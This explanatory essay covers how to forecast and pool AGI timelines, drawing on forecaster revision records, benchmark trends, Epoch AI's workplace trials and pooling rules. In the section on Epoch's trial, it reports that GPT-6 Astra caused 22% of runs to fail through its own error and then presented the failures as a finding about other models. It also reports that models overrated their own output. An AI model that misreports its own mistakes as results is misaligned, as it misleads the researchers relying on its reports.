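Some forecasters have been surprised in the same direction again and again, but this doesn't by itself show that they should have known better. In a 2023 essay about the risk of an AI catastrophe, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains that a good forecaster can sometimes predict the direction of their next revision, despite the popular belief that anyone who could would have made it already. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open a newspaper that reports the result, should expect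 to become more confident. They have a 99% chance of moving up to 100% and a 1% chance of falling to zero. The small likely rise and the large unlikely fall cancel out, so the *average* expected change is zero.

The benchmark example works the same way. Before the result, the forecaster who thinks the trend matters a great deal gives AGI by 2035 a 25% chance. If AI misses the score, the fast trend becomes less likely and that forecast falls to 19%. The forecast has an 80% chance of falling about 6 points and a 20% chance of rising about 23, so its expected change is about zero. This forecaster will usually move slightly later and occasionally much earlier, so a string of small moves in one direction can be reasonable.

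Carlsmith points out that nobody should see more than a 50% chance that their probability for something will later double, or more than a 10% chance that it will rise tenfold. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2030 a 5% chance but thinks there is a 40% chance they will later raise that forecast to 20%. That possibility alone contributes 0.4 × 20%, or 8%, to their average future forecast, so their present forecast should be at least 8%.

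Carlsmith found a mistake of this kind in his own work. He had estimated a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that AI capable of causing one would exist by then. Together, these figures implied a risk of only about 8% if such AI existed. When he imagined facing such systems, he expected to be far more worried than an 8% risk would justify, so his 5% was too low. He blames a gap between intellectual belief and gut feeling. He had expected language models to improve quickly, but was still shaken when he tried one that had improved.

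The same check works for AGI dates. A forecaster can imagine a result they already think likely, such as an AI that runs a small business for a year, and ask what date they would give after seeing it. If that date is much earlier than their present one, they should move their forecast most of the way to it now. Similarly, some sceptics say they will take AGI seriously once a particular group of experts does. If they think that will probably happen, they should already take it fairly seriously.

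But people may also overreact to a vivid demonstration. Carlsmith compares this to a fear of flying. Someone who knows they will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane shouldn't raise their estimate now. He generally trusts his future self more than his present one, though, because he will have seen more evidence by then.

### The record of revisions

FutureSearch, which sells AI research and forecasting tools, has tracked how well-known forecasters changed their predicted dates. Its *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* covers 13 people, including Kokotajlo, Amodei, Hassabis, Cotra and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, as well as Metaculus and FutureSearch itself. Each had made at least two forecasts of roughly the same event, the point when AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people.

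| Period | Direction of most revisions | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2025 | Earlier | A few, such as Tamay Besiroglu |
| During 2025 | Later | Only Todd moved earlier |
| January to April 2026 | Earlier | None among those who revised |

The forecasters' definitions differed somewhat, and FutureSearch rounded the time of each forecast to one of four points, so the dates are approximate. But the changes of direction are clear, and the November revisions were again towards earlier dates.

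If these forecasters were consistently too slow to respond to evidence, each revision would tend to be followed by another in the same direction. Someone who moved from 2040 to 2035 after a strong year, when the evidence justified 2031, would keep moving earlier as they absorbed it. If the forecasters overreacted, they would tend to reverse their revisions. In the record, two revisions reversed the one before, and the next continued in the same direction. That looks slightly more like overreaction, but three or four shifts are far too few to tell.

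The number of forecasters adds little evidence, because they all responded to the same events and read one another's forecasts. When a model exceeds everyone's expectations, 15 forecasters who revise correctly will all move their dates earlier, and after a year of mild disappointment they should all move them later. The later dates that forecasters gave in 2025 may therefore have been a fair response to what they knew, even though the following year made those dates look mistaken.

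FutureSearch repeats the popular rule that forecast revisions should be unpredictable, but then admits to feeling fairly sure which way its next one will go. By Carlsmith's standard, that is a problem only if FutureSearch also expects the average change to be earlier. A forecaster who sees a 70% chance of moving their date one year earlier and a 30% chance of moving it about two years later has no reason to move it today, because the possible changes roughly cancel out on average. If the later move would also be only one year, the average change is almost five months earlier, and the forecaster should make it now.

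### Two errors that recur

Repeated surprises in the same direction may also have a cause forecasters can fix, such as the two mistakes Todd found in his own forecasts.

One mistake was to expect a partial return to the old trend after progress sped up in 2024. This was reasonable at first, since an unusually good year is often partly luck. But the case for a return should weaken with every further period of fast progress. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 50% chance that the faster pace is real, and each six months of fast progress is twice as likely if it is real as if it isn't. After two years of fast progress, the odds that it is real are 16 to 1, and a forecast halfway between the two trends is no longer defensible. Todd says he also gave too little weight to the possibility that progress would speed up further.

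The other error was to assume that benchmark scores rise in a straight line. Progress is often steadier when measured by the odds of success, the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. If the odds double every period, a score of 2% rises to about 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 57%, 72%, 84% and then 91%. Someone who saw the first step and added two percentage points each period would expect 20% at the end. Forecasters usually work with the logarithm of the odds, called log-odds, because each doubling then adds the same amount.

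The best score on FrontierMath went from 2% to about 41% in roughly a year, which multiplied the odds by 34. If the odds kept growing at that rate, the score would reach about 91% after nine more months, while extending the percentages in a straight line gives 70%. The actual score in September 2026 was 94%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that its median expert expected 75% by the end of 2030. Panellists had seen a best score of 19%, so the median forecast implied that the odds would rise about 13-fold in more than five years, much less than they had risen in 2025 alone.

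The right scale is easy to pick after the fact, and log-odds don't always work. Faulty questions can keep scores below 100%, and developers may lose interest in a benchmark or start to train for it. AI Digest's respondents expected a rapid climb on SWE-bench Verified and forecast too high a score. Even so, log-odds are a better starting point than percentages. Todd says he had corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and forecast more accurately afterwards.

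### What a public change of mind is worth

Some of the best-known AI researchers have said publicly that they were wrong. In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton told the *New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. Yoshua Bengio also shortened his estimate that year, from decades or more to a range starting at about five years. Croxton's November 2026 article takes its title, "I was seriously wrong", from another such admission.

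A change of mind can be more informative than a repeated opinion, because people are usually reluctant to give up a view. Amodei has predicted rapid progress for years, so hearing it from him again adds little. Hinton gave up a long-standing view, and his reason bears directly on AGI. He argued that copies of a digital model can share what each one learns, while people have to teach one another slowly.

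However, reversals are easy to count twice. If ten forecasters move their dates because of METR's estimate, a reader who has already taken the estimate into account learns much less from them than from ten independent studies. The forecasters still add some information, since they may understand the estimate better than the reader does. Reporters are also more likely to quote a forecaster who changed their mind than one who read the same report and kept their date.

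Marcus called Schmidt's prediction of world-class AI mathematicians "pure fantasy", according to Todd. He could fairly reply that his main objection to neural networks is that they are unreliable outside their training data, not that they are bad at mathematics. But AI has now proved a result that nobody had proved before, which takes much more than copying the training data, so he has more to explain than someone who expected it.

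### Over-correcting and moving the goalposts

A forecaster who has just been badly wrong may overcorrect, most easily by treating related surprises as separate ones. In the worked example, one surprising score raised the chance of AGI by 2035 from 25% to 48%. If the same new model then gets an equally surprising score on a second benchmark, the forecast should stay close to 48%, because the second score was almost certain given the first. Repeating the calculation as if the two scores were unrelated would wrongly raise the forecast to 58%. The Navier–Stokes solution, the 372 papers and the Riemann proof appeared within three months and came from similar models at two companies, so they are much weaker evidence that AGI is coming soon than 374 unrelated results would be.

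A rough test of whether someone's forecasts swing too much is to add up the squares of every change in their probability for an event until the outcome is known. For someone who revises correctly, the total should average p(1 − p), where p is their first forecast. Starting from 25%, that is 0.19. A forecaster who has moved by 20 percentage points five times has already reached 0.20, even though the question about AGI is still unresolved. A single high total could be bad luck, but a group of forecasters whose totals usually exceed the expected average are overreacting to the news.

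The opposite mistake is to refuse to revise a forecast and decide after each success that the test never mattered. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI solved a Millennium problem. He complains of a "neverending shell game" in which people deny that they ever doubted the latest achievement, then name a new one that would impress them.

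Sometimes people are right to drop a test. Chess seemed to require general intelligence until a machine won without it, which showed that chess doesn't require it. But a forecaster should treat success and failure consistently. In the worked example, reaching the score raised the forecast to 48% only because missing it would have lowered it to 19%. A sceptic who in 2025 cited AI's lack of a Millennium solution as evidence against AGI can't call the solution irrelevant in 2026. Carlsmith describes the same inconsistency in the other direction. In 2018 he overheard someone worried about AI say they would accept experimental evidence that it was dangerous but only theoretical arguments that it was safe.

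Definitions of AGI became harder to meet when people dropped chess and conversation as sufficient tests, and easier to meet when common definitions left out physical work. A forecaster can guard against both kinds of change by writing down, before the result is known, which definition they are using and what date they would give after a success and after a failure. LEAP's definition is precise enough for this, but its question is whether most panellists will *agree* that AGI exists. Their private standards could rise with each new model, which would delay agreement even if the technology had already met the written definition.

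## Does accuracy about tests carry over to AGI?

A forecaster with a good record on benchmarks can judge how fast test scores will rise. Putting a date on AGI also requires judging how much useful work a machine with those scores could do and how much it would still lack, and contests in forecasting benchmark scores don't test that judgment.

### Do accurate forecasters share a view of the long term?

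The Forecasting Research Institute ran the 2022 Persuasion Tournament partly to learn whether people who are accurate about the near future hold similar views about the distant future. After 38 questions resolved, it divided the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and those estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

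Accurate forecasters may still be better judges of the long term. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the Institute could check only whether accurate forecasters favoured one long-term view, and they didn't. The 38 questions used to measure accuracy give only a rough estimate of one person's skill, and many were about climate technology or weapons rather than AI. The long-range questions were about catastrophes, and someone can expect AGI soon without expecting it to cause one.

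Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of debate, with incentives to share the best arguments, barely changed the forecasts of either specialists or superforecasters, and the participants still disagreed. Those most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, so the accuracy of their short-term forecasts couldn't show whether they were right to worry.

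Respondents to the AI Digest survey also gave dates for HLMI, which allows a more direct comparison. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores for 2025 than those who expected it later, but they were no more accurate. Individual accuracy scores ranged from about −6 to 2, where higher is better. Epoch AI found that the early group averaged −0.014 and the later group +0.059. If both groups were equally skilled, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 39% of the time.

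However, nine in ten respondents to the survey expected HLMI by 2040, so the result mostly compares people who said 2028 with people who said 2035. It can't show how someone who expects AGI in 2070 would have done.

### Same scores, different dates

People with later dates for AGI predicted benchmark scores just as well as people with earlier ones. Epoch AI explains that someone can expect AGI late without expecting test scores to rise slowly, because they think the tests are a poor guide to AGI. It gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was then about 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the automation company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. They can agree on next year's scores but disagree about what those scores imply about AGI.

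Suppose an index of AI capability rises by 15 points a year, and two forecasters both predict this correctly. One thinks AGI requires another 60 points and the other thinks it requires another 450, so one expects AGI in four years and the other in 30. Their forecasts of the index will be equally accurate for the first four years, so anyone who has to choose between the two dates before then can't use the forecasters' track records to do it.

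A forecaster's record of predicting benchmarks matters more when their AGI date depends on those predictions. Someone who said in 2021 that AGI was far off because language models would never manage contest mathematics was wrong about the reason, so their date deserves less trust. Erdil has a different reason, which no score on a mathematics test would refute.

### The calibration problem

Sarma and colleagues list three obstacles to judging how well calibrated anyone is about AGI. First, AGI hasn't happened, so no forecast of its arrival has come true yet. Second, a forecaster who is well calibrated on whether an AI will score above 90% on a particular exam by a particular date may be poorly calibrated on when AI will reach human-level intelligence, which is further away and harder to define. Third, nobody has evidence about how much weight to give AI researchers' knowledge of the technology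 relative to superforecasters' skill at forecasting.

In the Persuasion Tournament, AI experts had an edge on the four main AI questions, which involved predicting test scores and an exam result. This is some reason to give their shorter forecasts more weight. Using it to weight AGI forecasts assumes that skill at predicting test results carries over to predicting AGI, which is the point in dispute.

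Long-range forecasts in other fields provide little help. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser, then at Open Philanthropy, reviewed the accuracy of past forecasts made ten or more years ahead and concluded that he could learn very little from them. Many were too vague to score, few included probabilities, and there was usually no simple rule to compare them with. He found that hardly anyone had tested long-range forecasting properly, though his conclusion is often mistaken for evidence that it fails.

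*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, a 2023 paper by Philip Tetlock and three co-authors, is one of the few proper tests of long-range forecasting. It scored forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for the next five, ten and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster with time for borders, where specialists had no short-range advantage.

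This is modest evidence that people who forecast well over short periods can also do so over longer ones when the subject stays the same. A specialist who is good at predicting which countries will have nuclear weapons in five years is answering the same kind of question when asked about 25 years. An AI forecaster who moves from predicting benchmark scores to predicting AGI changes the subject as well as the period. Even if AGI were only two years away, the forecaster would still have to know what test scores imply about everything the tests don't measure.

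### Why tests are easier than jobs

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives three reasons why benchmark scores exceed practical ability. First, researchers prefer benchmarks that a computer can grade, because they can run them cheaply on every new model. Second, researchers tend to design benchmarks to separate the latest models from older ones, not to compare models with people. Third, companies sometimes train models specifically to do well on the benchmarks.

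Training for the test is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Sarma and colleagues describe what happened to MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exams. GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, close to the roughly 90% that human experts score. But when researchers hid one of the answer options and asked GPT-4 to supply it, it did so correctly 57% of the time. GPT-4 had probably seen some of the questions in training, so part of the rise in scores may have come from memorization.

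Even a benchmark without leaks can leave out what makes a job hard. AI had passed human-expert level on RE-Bench, the machine-learning benchmark, by the end of 2025, yet AI companies still needed their researchers. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench tasks are unusually clean. They give quick feedback and rarely require doing several things at once, while a real project may involve millions of lines of code.

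The newest benchmarks have the same limitation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the latest of Chollet's puzzle benchmarks. If test scores translated directly into job performance, a model with those results should do very well at office work.

### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

Epoch AI tested this by giving models the work of its own staff. In an earlier attempt, described in *How close is AI to taking my job?*, one researcher, Anson Ho, tried in February 2026 to hand over some of his regular tasks to AI. It failed all of them, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

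In October, Epoch tested six models on 11 tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list five kinds of work: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of research projects. Each model received about as much background as a new employee, its own workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. The researchers graded the results against the requirements they would set for a colleague, so a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task.

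Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. They did best at well-defined jobs such as coding and data analysis, and worst at tasks that called for judgement. Hong and colleagues describe a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' output too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A competent research assistant would be expected to notice the mistake, but few benchmarks check whether a model does.

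Epoch AI repeated the trial in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they rated their own output above better work by people.

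The two leading models were roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, but 17 points apart on tasks from Epoch's own work. Someone could have predicted both models' benchmark results perfectly and still not known which would do better on those tasks. But one small organisation's tasks are a narrow sample of office work, and there are so few of them that one or two unusual results can shift an average by several points.

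A score of 65% doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to doing the job. Hong and colleagues point out that models may have met the easier requirements first, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised each of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and an AI has the same chance of meeting each one, independent of the others.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
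|---|---|
| 65% | 1.3% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Real mistakes aren't independent, so these figures are only an illustration. But they show how AI could improve steadily for years while producing almost nothing that people can use unchecked, and then quickly take over many tasks. Epoch has already seen this happen with one task, basic chart-making. It dropped that task from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and the staff now partly automate that step.

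### Paid work is improving quickly from a low level

The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work, including architectural drawings, animations and web applications. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare AI output on real freelance projects with what a paid professional delivered. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

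The best agent scored 2.5% when the index launched in October 2025. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, reports that by July 2026 GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 16.1%. The top score had risen more than sixfold in nine months, but the best model still fell short on about five in six projects.

Both people who expect AGI soon and people who expect it late can cite the index, because the best score rose sixfold but still means failure on five projects in six. The odds of success implied by that score rose about 7.5-fold, and if they kept growing at that rate, the score would reach about 59% in April 2027. Someone who thinks that clean tests exaggerate progress should expect a much lower figure, so the index could help to test Lifland's view against Erdil's sooner than another mathematics benchmark would. However, a freelance project comes with written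 instructions and a clear end, which many jobs lack.

### Has AI become useful more slowly than expected?

The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel has said that models are becoming more impressive as fast as people who expect AGI soon predict, but more useful only as fast as people who expect it later predict. The AI Digest survey partly supports him, since respondents were good at predicting benchmark scores and worse at predicting effects on the world.

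But their largest error about those effects was an underestimate. AI companies' revenue at the end of 2025 was nearly twice the median forecast. Epoch AI notes that these respondents expected faster progress than almost anyone, so by this measure AI became useful faster than people had predicted, whether they expected AGI early or late. Workers also used AI for more of their tasks than most forecasters had expected.

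Revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness. It includes spending by customers who are only experimenting, and it leaves out the value, often large, that other people get from free services. The level of revenue matters as well as its growth. At the end of 2025, three leading companies were earning $30.4 billion a year, about 0.03% of a world economy of roughly $100 trillion, so revenue can beat every forecast for several years without showing that AI can do most people's jobs.

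There is less evidence about employment. Dominguez (2026), in *The Agent Workforce Kit*, summarizes a study of Anthropic's workforce that the company published in October 2026. By August, Anthropic's AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Over roughly the same period, junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires. This drop is what you would expect to see early on if Dario Amodei was right when he said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

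However, the junior share of new hires would have fallen just as far if Anthropic had hired the same number of juniors as before and almost four times as many senior people. Anthropic is also a very unusual employer. The same study found that an agent spends about 80% of an interactive session waiting for a person to reply, so the long hours that agents run don't mean people have become unnecessary.

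Todd reports no large effects on employment or growth across the economy so far, but forecasters mostly hadn't predicted large effects by now. Even the AI company employees in the Chicago Fed paper expected growth only slightly above the usual forecast. An engineer who expects AGI in 2029 and an economist who expects it in 2060 could both have predicted ordinary growth in 2026, so these data can't yet show which of them understands AI better.

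### Measuring the remaining distance

The cognitive test on which GPT-5 scored 57% is meant to measure directly how far AI is from AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as full marks on the test's ten components, which is the level of a well-educated adult. Gary Marcus, a sceptic, and Eric Schmidt, who has predicted rapid progress, are both co-authors, so people with very different expectations can accept the same measure.

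Hendrycks and colleagues base their method on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed from over a century of research into which mental abilities tend to go together. They test each component with tasks like those in human intelligence tests, and each is worth up to 10 points out of a total of 100.

| Component | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
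| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's zero for storing memories means it didn't reliably retain anything new from one session to the next. The tests check, for example, whether a model still follows a user's correction later without a reminder, and whether it can recall the gist of a story after a delay.

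These scores are old for this field. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed GPT-5 as the newest model on the definition's website, and a November paper, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), used the same table. A current model would probably score higher, but its famous proofs, or solving a Millennium Prize problem, would not raise its score, because the mathematics component stops at calculus and GPT-5 already had full marks on it.

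The table can suggest AGI in a few years or no AGI by current methods, depending on whether you extend the trend in the total score or in each component. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points more in total, and at that pace a model would reach 100 in early 2029. But the gains came from only seven of the ten components. The other three didn't improve at all, so extending their trends never gets them to the full 10 points.

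The total also depends on how you combine the components. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted them equally to reward breadth and took an ordinary average, which lets a high score on one component make up for a low score on another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, allows much less of this, and GPT-5's is zero because one of its scores is zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) combines the results of many such averages, from lenient to strict, and puts GPT-5 at about 24%.

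The right way to average the scores depends on how much a particular weakness matters in practice, so neither figure is the true distance to AGI. Suppose two systems both score 90. One gets 9 out of 10 on every component, and the other gets full marks on nine of them but can't store memories. The first might do most desk jobs with a little supervision, but the second would start each day with no memory of its earlier work. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that a system that beats people in 80% of domains could be close to AGI or far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

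It is also uncertain how long the last component will take. A new training method might fix memory within months, or researchers might work on it for twenty years. Developers can also work around the problem by letting a model keep written notes and search them later. That may be good enough for a bookkeeper's job but not for a manager's, and a trial on the job would be a better way to find out than a memory test.

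The low scores on freelance work are a reason not to read too much into the total score on the cognitive test. A reader commenting on the October article by Hong and colleagues pointed out that GPT-5, which scored 57% on the test, had completed only 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index to a professional standard. Hendrycks and colleagues state that their score doesn't directly predict automation, since it measures the abilities of an educated adult, not professional expertise. A model that scored 100% could still fail to meet LEAP's definition, which compares AI with strong professionals.

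## How can a non-expert combine conflicting forecasts?

Someone who can't judge whether current methods will lead to AGI still has to decide how much to rely on people who disagree about it. One approach is to turn every forecast into an answer to the same question, pool the answers, and adjust the result only where there is good evidence for doing so.

### Put every forecast on the same question

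A non-expert can start by choosing one definition of AGI and one year, then working out the probability each group gives for AGI by that year. Probabilities are easier to combine than dates, because one very late date can dominate an average. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median time given for a 50% chance of full automation of labour was 70 years, but Adamczewski reports a mean of about 784,000 years.

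80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares the years by which five groups give AGI a 25% chance of arriving, which range from 2026 to 2047. The probability is the same for every group, but their definitions of AGI differ and some of the forecasts date from 2022. A reader can correct for both problems, at least roughly.

Suppose a group forecasts a 60% chance that a superhuman AI researcher will exist by the end of 2027, and the reader wants the chance of AGI by the end of 2030. If AGI has a 70% chance of following within three years, the chance of reaching it this way is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. The total would be a little higher because the superhuman researcher could arrive after 2027 and still lead to AGI by the end of 2030. The reader should record the 70% as a separate forecast.

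Old forecasts need updating because some of the years they covered have passed. For example, someone in 2022 might have given AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and a 40% chance by 2035. If 2026 ends without AGI, the first 10 points are ruled out, which leaves 30 of the remaining 90 points for arrival by 2035. That implies a 33% chance, before allowing for anything else the person has learned since 2022.

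### Three ways to pool

Suppose that, after conversion, three groups give AGI by a certain year a chance of 95%, 30% and 2%.

| Rule | Working | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | (95 + 30 + 2) / 3 | 42% |
| Average the log-odds | Cube root of 19 × 0.43 × 0.020 = odds of 0.55 | 35% |
| Weight the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 47.5 + 9 + 0.4 | 57% |

Averaging probabilities makes sense if one group is roughly right but the reader can't tell which. The 95% might come from people who assume that current methods are enough, and the 2% from people who assume they aren't. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a forum essay, defends the plain average on these grounds and shows that averaging log odds can give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose three experts divide their forecasts among AGI before 2035, AGI between 2035 and 2060, and AGI later or never.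 Each gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. Averaging their log odds gives each outcome about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%, even though one of the three must happen.

Averaging log-odds works better when some forecasters have seen more of the evidence, because better-informed people tend to give more extreme answers and this method gives extreme answers more influence. One commenter on the essay simulated experts who had each followed the same stream of evidence up to a different point, and averaging log-odds did better than averaging probabilities. The extra influence is a problem if the extreme forecaster is merely overconfident. If the lowest group above said 0.02% instead of 2%, the plain average would still be about 42%, but the log-odds average would fall to 11%, and an answer of exactly zero would make it zero. Adamczewski couldn't use the method on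 the AI Impacts survey because so many of the fitted curves were practically at 0% or 100%.

On short-range questions, averaging log-odds has been more accurate than averaging probabilities. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested pooling rules on geopolitical forecasts by more than 1,300 people, and averaging log-odds beat both the plain average and the median. On about 850 Metaculus questions, averaging log-odds had a Brier score of 0.130, against 0.138 for averaging probabilities (lower is better). Giving recent forecasts more weight improved both scores by about twice that difference.

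*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that no rule for combining forecasts has every property a reader might want. A weighted average of probabilities is the only rule that both keeps any answer everyone agrees on and bases the combined probability of an event solely on the probabilities people gave that event. But when everyone learns the same new fact, the result can depend on whether they update before or after their forecasts are combined, which it shouldn't. Averaging log-odds avoids this problem.

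For AGI, the plain average is the safer default, because much of the disagreement is about which assumptions are right, and nobody has a track record that would justify trusting a forecast as extreme as 2% or 95%. In the example, switching between the two rules changes the answer by 7 points, compared with 15 points for changing the weights.

### Why ten experts may count as two

Averaging works best when some forecasts are too high and others too low, so that the errors cancel. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) note in *Forecast combinations*, a review of more than fifty years of research, that this rarely happens, because forecasters use similar methods and overlapping information.

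Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, n experts are equally accurate and every pair of them has errors with correlation ρ. Their average is then as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.3, ten experts are worth 2.7. Gaba, in *Question the Consensus of Experts*, cites research that found an average correlation of 0.6 among managers' sales forecasts. At that level ten people are worth 1.6 and a thousand are worth less than 1.7, so adding more of them is almost useless.

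When experts with separate evidence move a forecast in the same direction, their combined forecast should move further than either one's. Suppose the probability of AGI by some year starts at 50%, and two people who have studied different evidence each lower it to 25%. Each has found evidence that favours "no" by 3 to 1, so together they have 9 to 1, which gives a probability of 10%. Statisticians therefore sometimes push an average towards 0% or 100%, which they call extremizing. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) recommends extremizing a lot when forecasters use widely different sources and little when they collaborate closely. AI forecasters read the same METR reports and one another's posts, so a reader should not extremize their average.

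Shared biases can do more damage than shared information. *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026) reports a group prediction experiment in which people in groups that started with a larger common bias made larger errors, even after the analysis adjusted for each person's own bias. They also gave more weight to their peers' opinions. Agreement in a biased group can therefore make its members trust one another more.

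*Neutral Pivoting* (2024) offers a partial remedy. Forecasters give their own forecasts and also guess the average of the others' forecasts. The corrected forecast is three times the average forecast minus twice the average guess. If a panel's average forecast is 40% and its average guess is 35%, the corrected forecast is 120 − 70, or 50%. The idea is that people expect others to rely on what everybody knows, so the gap between 40% and 35% comes from private knowledge. But if all the forecasters have the same blind spot and expect the others to have it too, there is no gap, and the method leaves the average unchanged.

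A reader without such data can count sources of evidence instead of people, and treat the revisions that followed METR's November estimate as roughly one source. The forecasts from *AI 2027* and Samotsvety, a superforecasting group in the 80,000 Hours comparison, also overlap, because Eli Lifland worked on *AI 2027* and helped lead Samotsvety.

In the Chicago Fed working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), economic forecasts differed more within groups, such as economists and superforecasters, than between them. Choosing one group over another therefore matters less than it seems, and a group's median hides most of the disagreement.

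### How much should a track record count?

A common rule weights forecasters in inverse proportion to their Brier score, the mean squared error of their past probability forecasts. Scores of 0.10, 0.17 and 0.25 would give roughly the weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the example. To receive those weights, the group at 2% would need a past record no better than always saying 50%, and the group at 95% would need a very good one.

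The gap is smaller in the record on AI. If we treat the four AI questions in the Persuasion Tournament as yes-or-no events, the experts' average squared error was about 0.58 and the superforecasters' was 0.82. The rule then gives the experts 58% of the weight. If the experts gave AGI a 40% chance and the superforecasters 20%, the pooled forecast would be 32%, compared with 30% under equal weights. If we used all 38 resolved questions, on which the two groups were about equally accurate, the pooled forecast would stay close to 30%.

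More elaborate weights often make forecasts worse. Wang and colleagues found that equal weights are surprisingly hard to beat, largely because a short record gives a noisy estimate of who is better. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) points out that past errors may also become a poor guide when conditions change. Someone's record on image recognition in 2019 may not be much help in assessing their judgement of AI agents in 2027.

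Giving better forecasters more weight can help when they have long track records. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, an analysis of Metaculus by one of its employees, found that forecasts from only the five to 30 users with the best reputations were almost always worse than forecasts from the whole crowd. The site's algorithm, which included everyone but gave better forecasters more weight, usually did best. It also pushed the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%, so the weighting may not explain all of the improvement. Nobody has a comparable record on AGI, so a reader should start with equal weights and adjust them only slightly.

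### Should a group that keeps being late have its dates moved earlier?

Suppose a group has predicted AI progress too late for three years running, and its median for AGI is now 2040. If advances have taken about half as long as the group expected, halving the remaining 14 years would give 2033. The argument for this correction is that an error with a lasting cause will recur. For example, people who extend benchmark scores in a straight line will keep predicting progress too late until they change their method.

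Halving a group's predicted wait may overcorrect if the group has already adjusted its forecast. If its members would once have said 2054, but halved the wait themselves to reach 2040, halving it again corrects the same mistake twice. Groups do sometimes correct themselves, as AI researchers did after ChatGPT and superforecasters seem to have done since 2022.

Metaculus's pooled forecasts appear to have been too cautious before about 2020, and extremizing them (moving them closer to 0% or 100%) would have improved them. The forecasters then got better, and most of the benefit of extremizing disappeared.

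Three late years are also weaker evidence than they sound. If early and late years were equally likely and independent, three in a row would be all early or all late one time in four, and in practice the years aren't independent.

A reader should therefore look first at forecasts the group made after its last big revision. If those forecasts still predicted events later than they happened, a correction is reasonable, but only for the kind of task where the group made that error. If too few of them have resolved to tell, the reader can average the original and corrected forecasts. For example, if the group's forecast is 40% as it stands and 60% when corrected, a reader who thinks there is an even chance that the group has already adjusted should use 50%.

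### Three alternatives to asking people

| Method | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Extrapolating a trend | Progress keeps its pace, and some level of the measure amounts to AGI |
| Modelling computing power | A known amount of computing power is enough for AGI |
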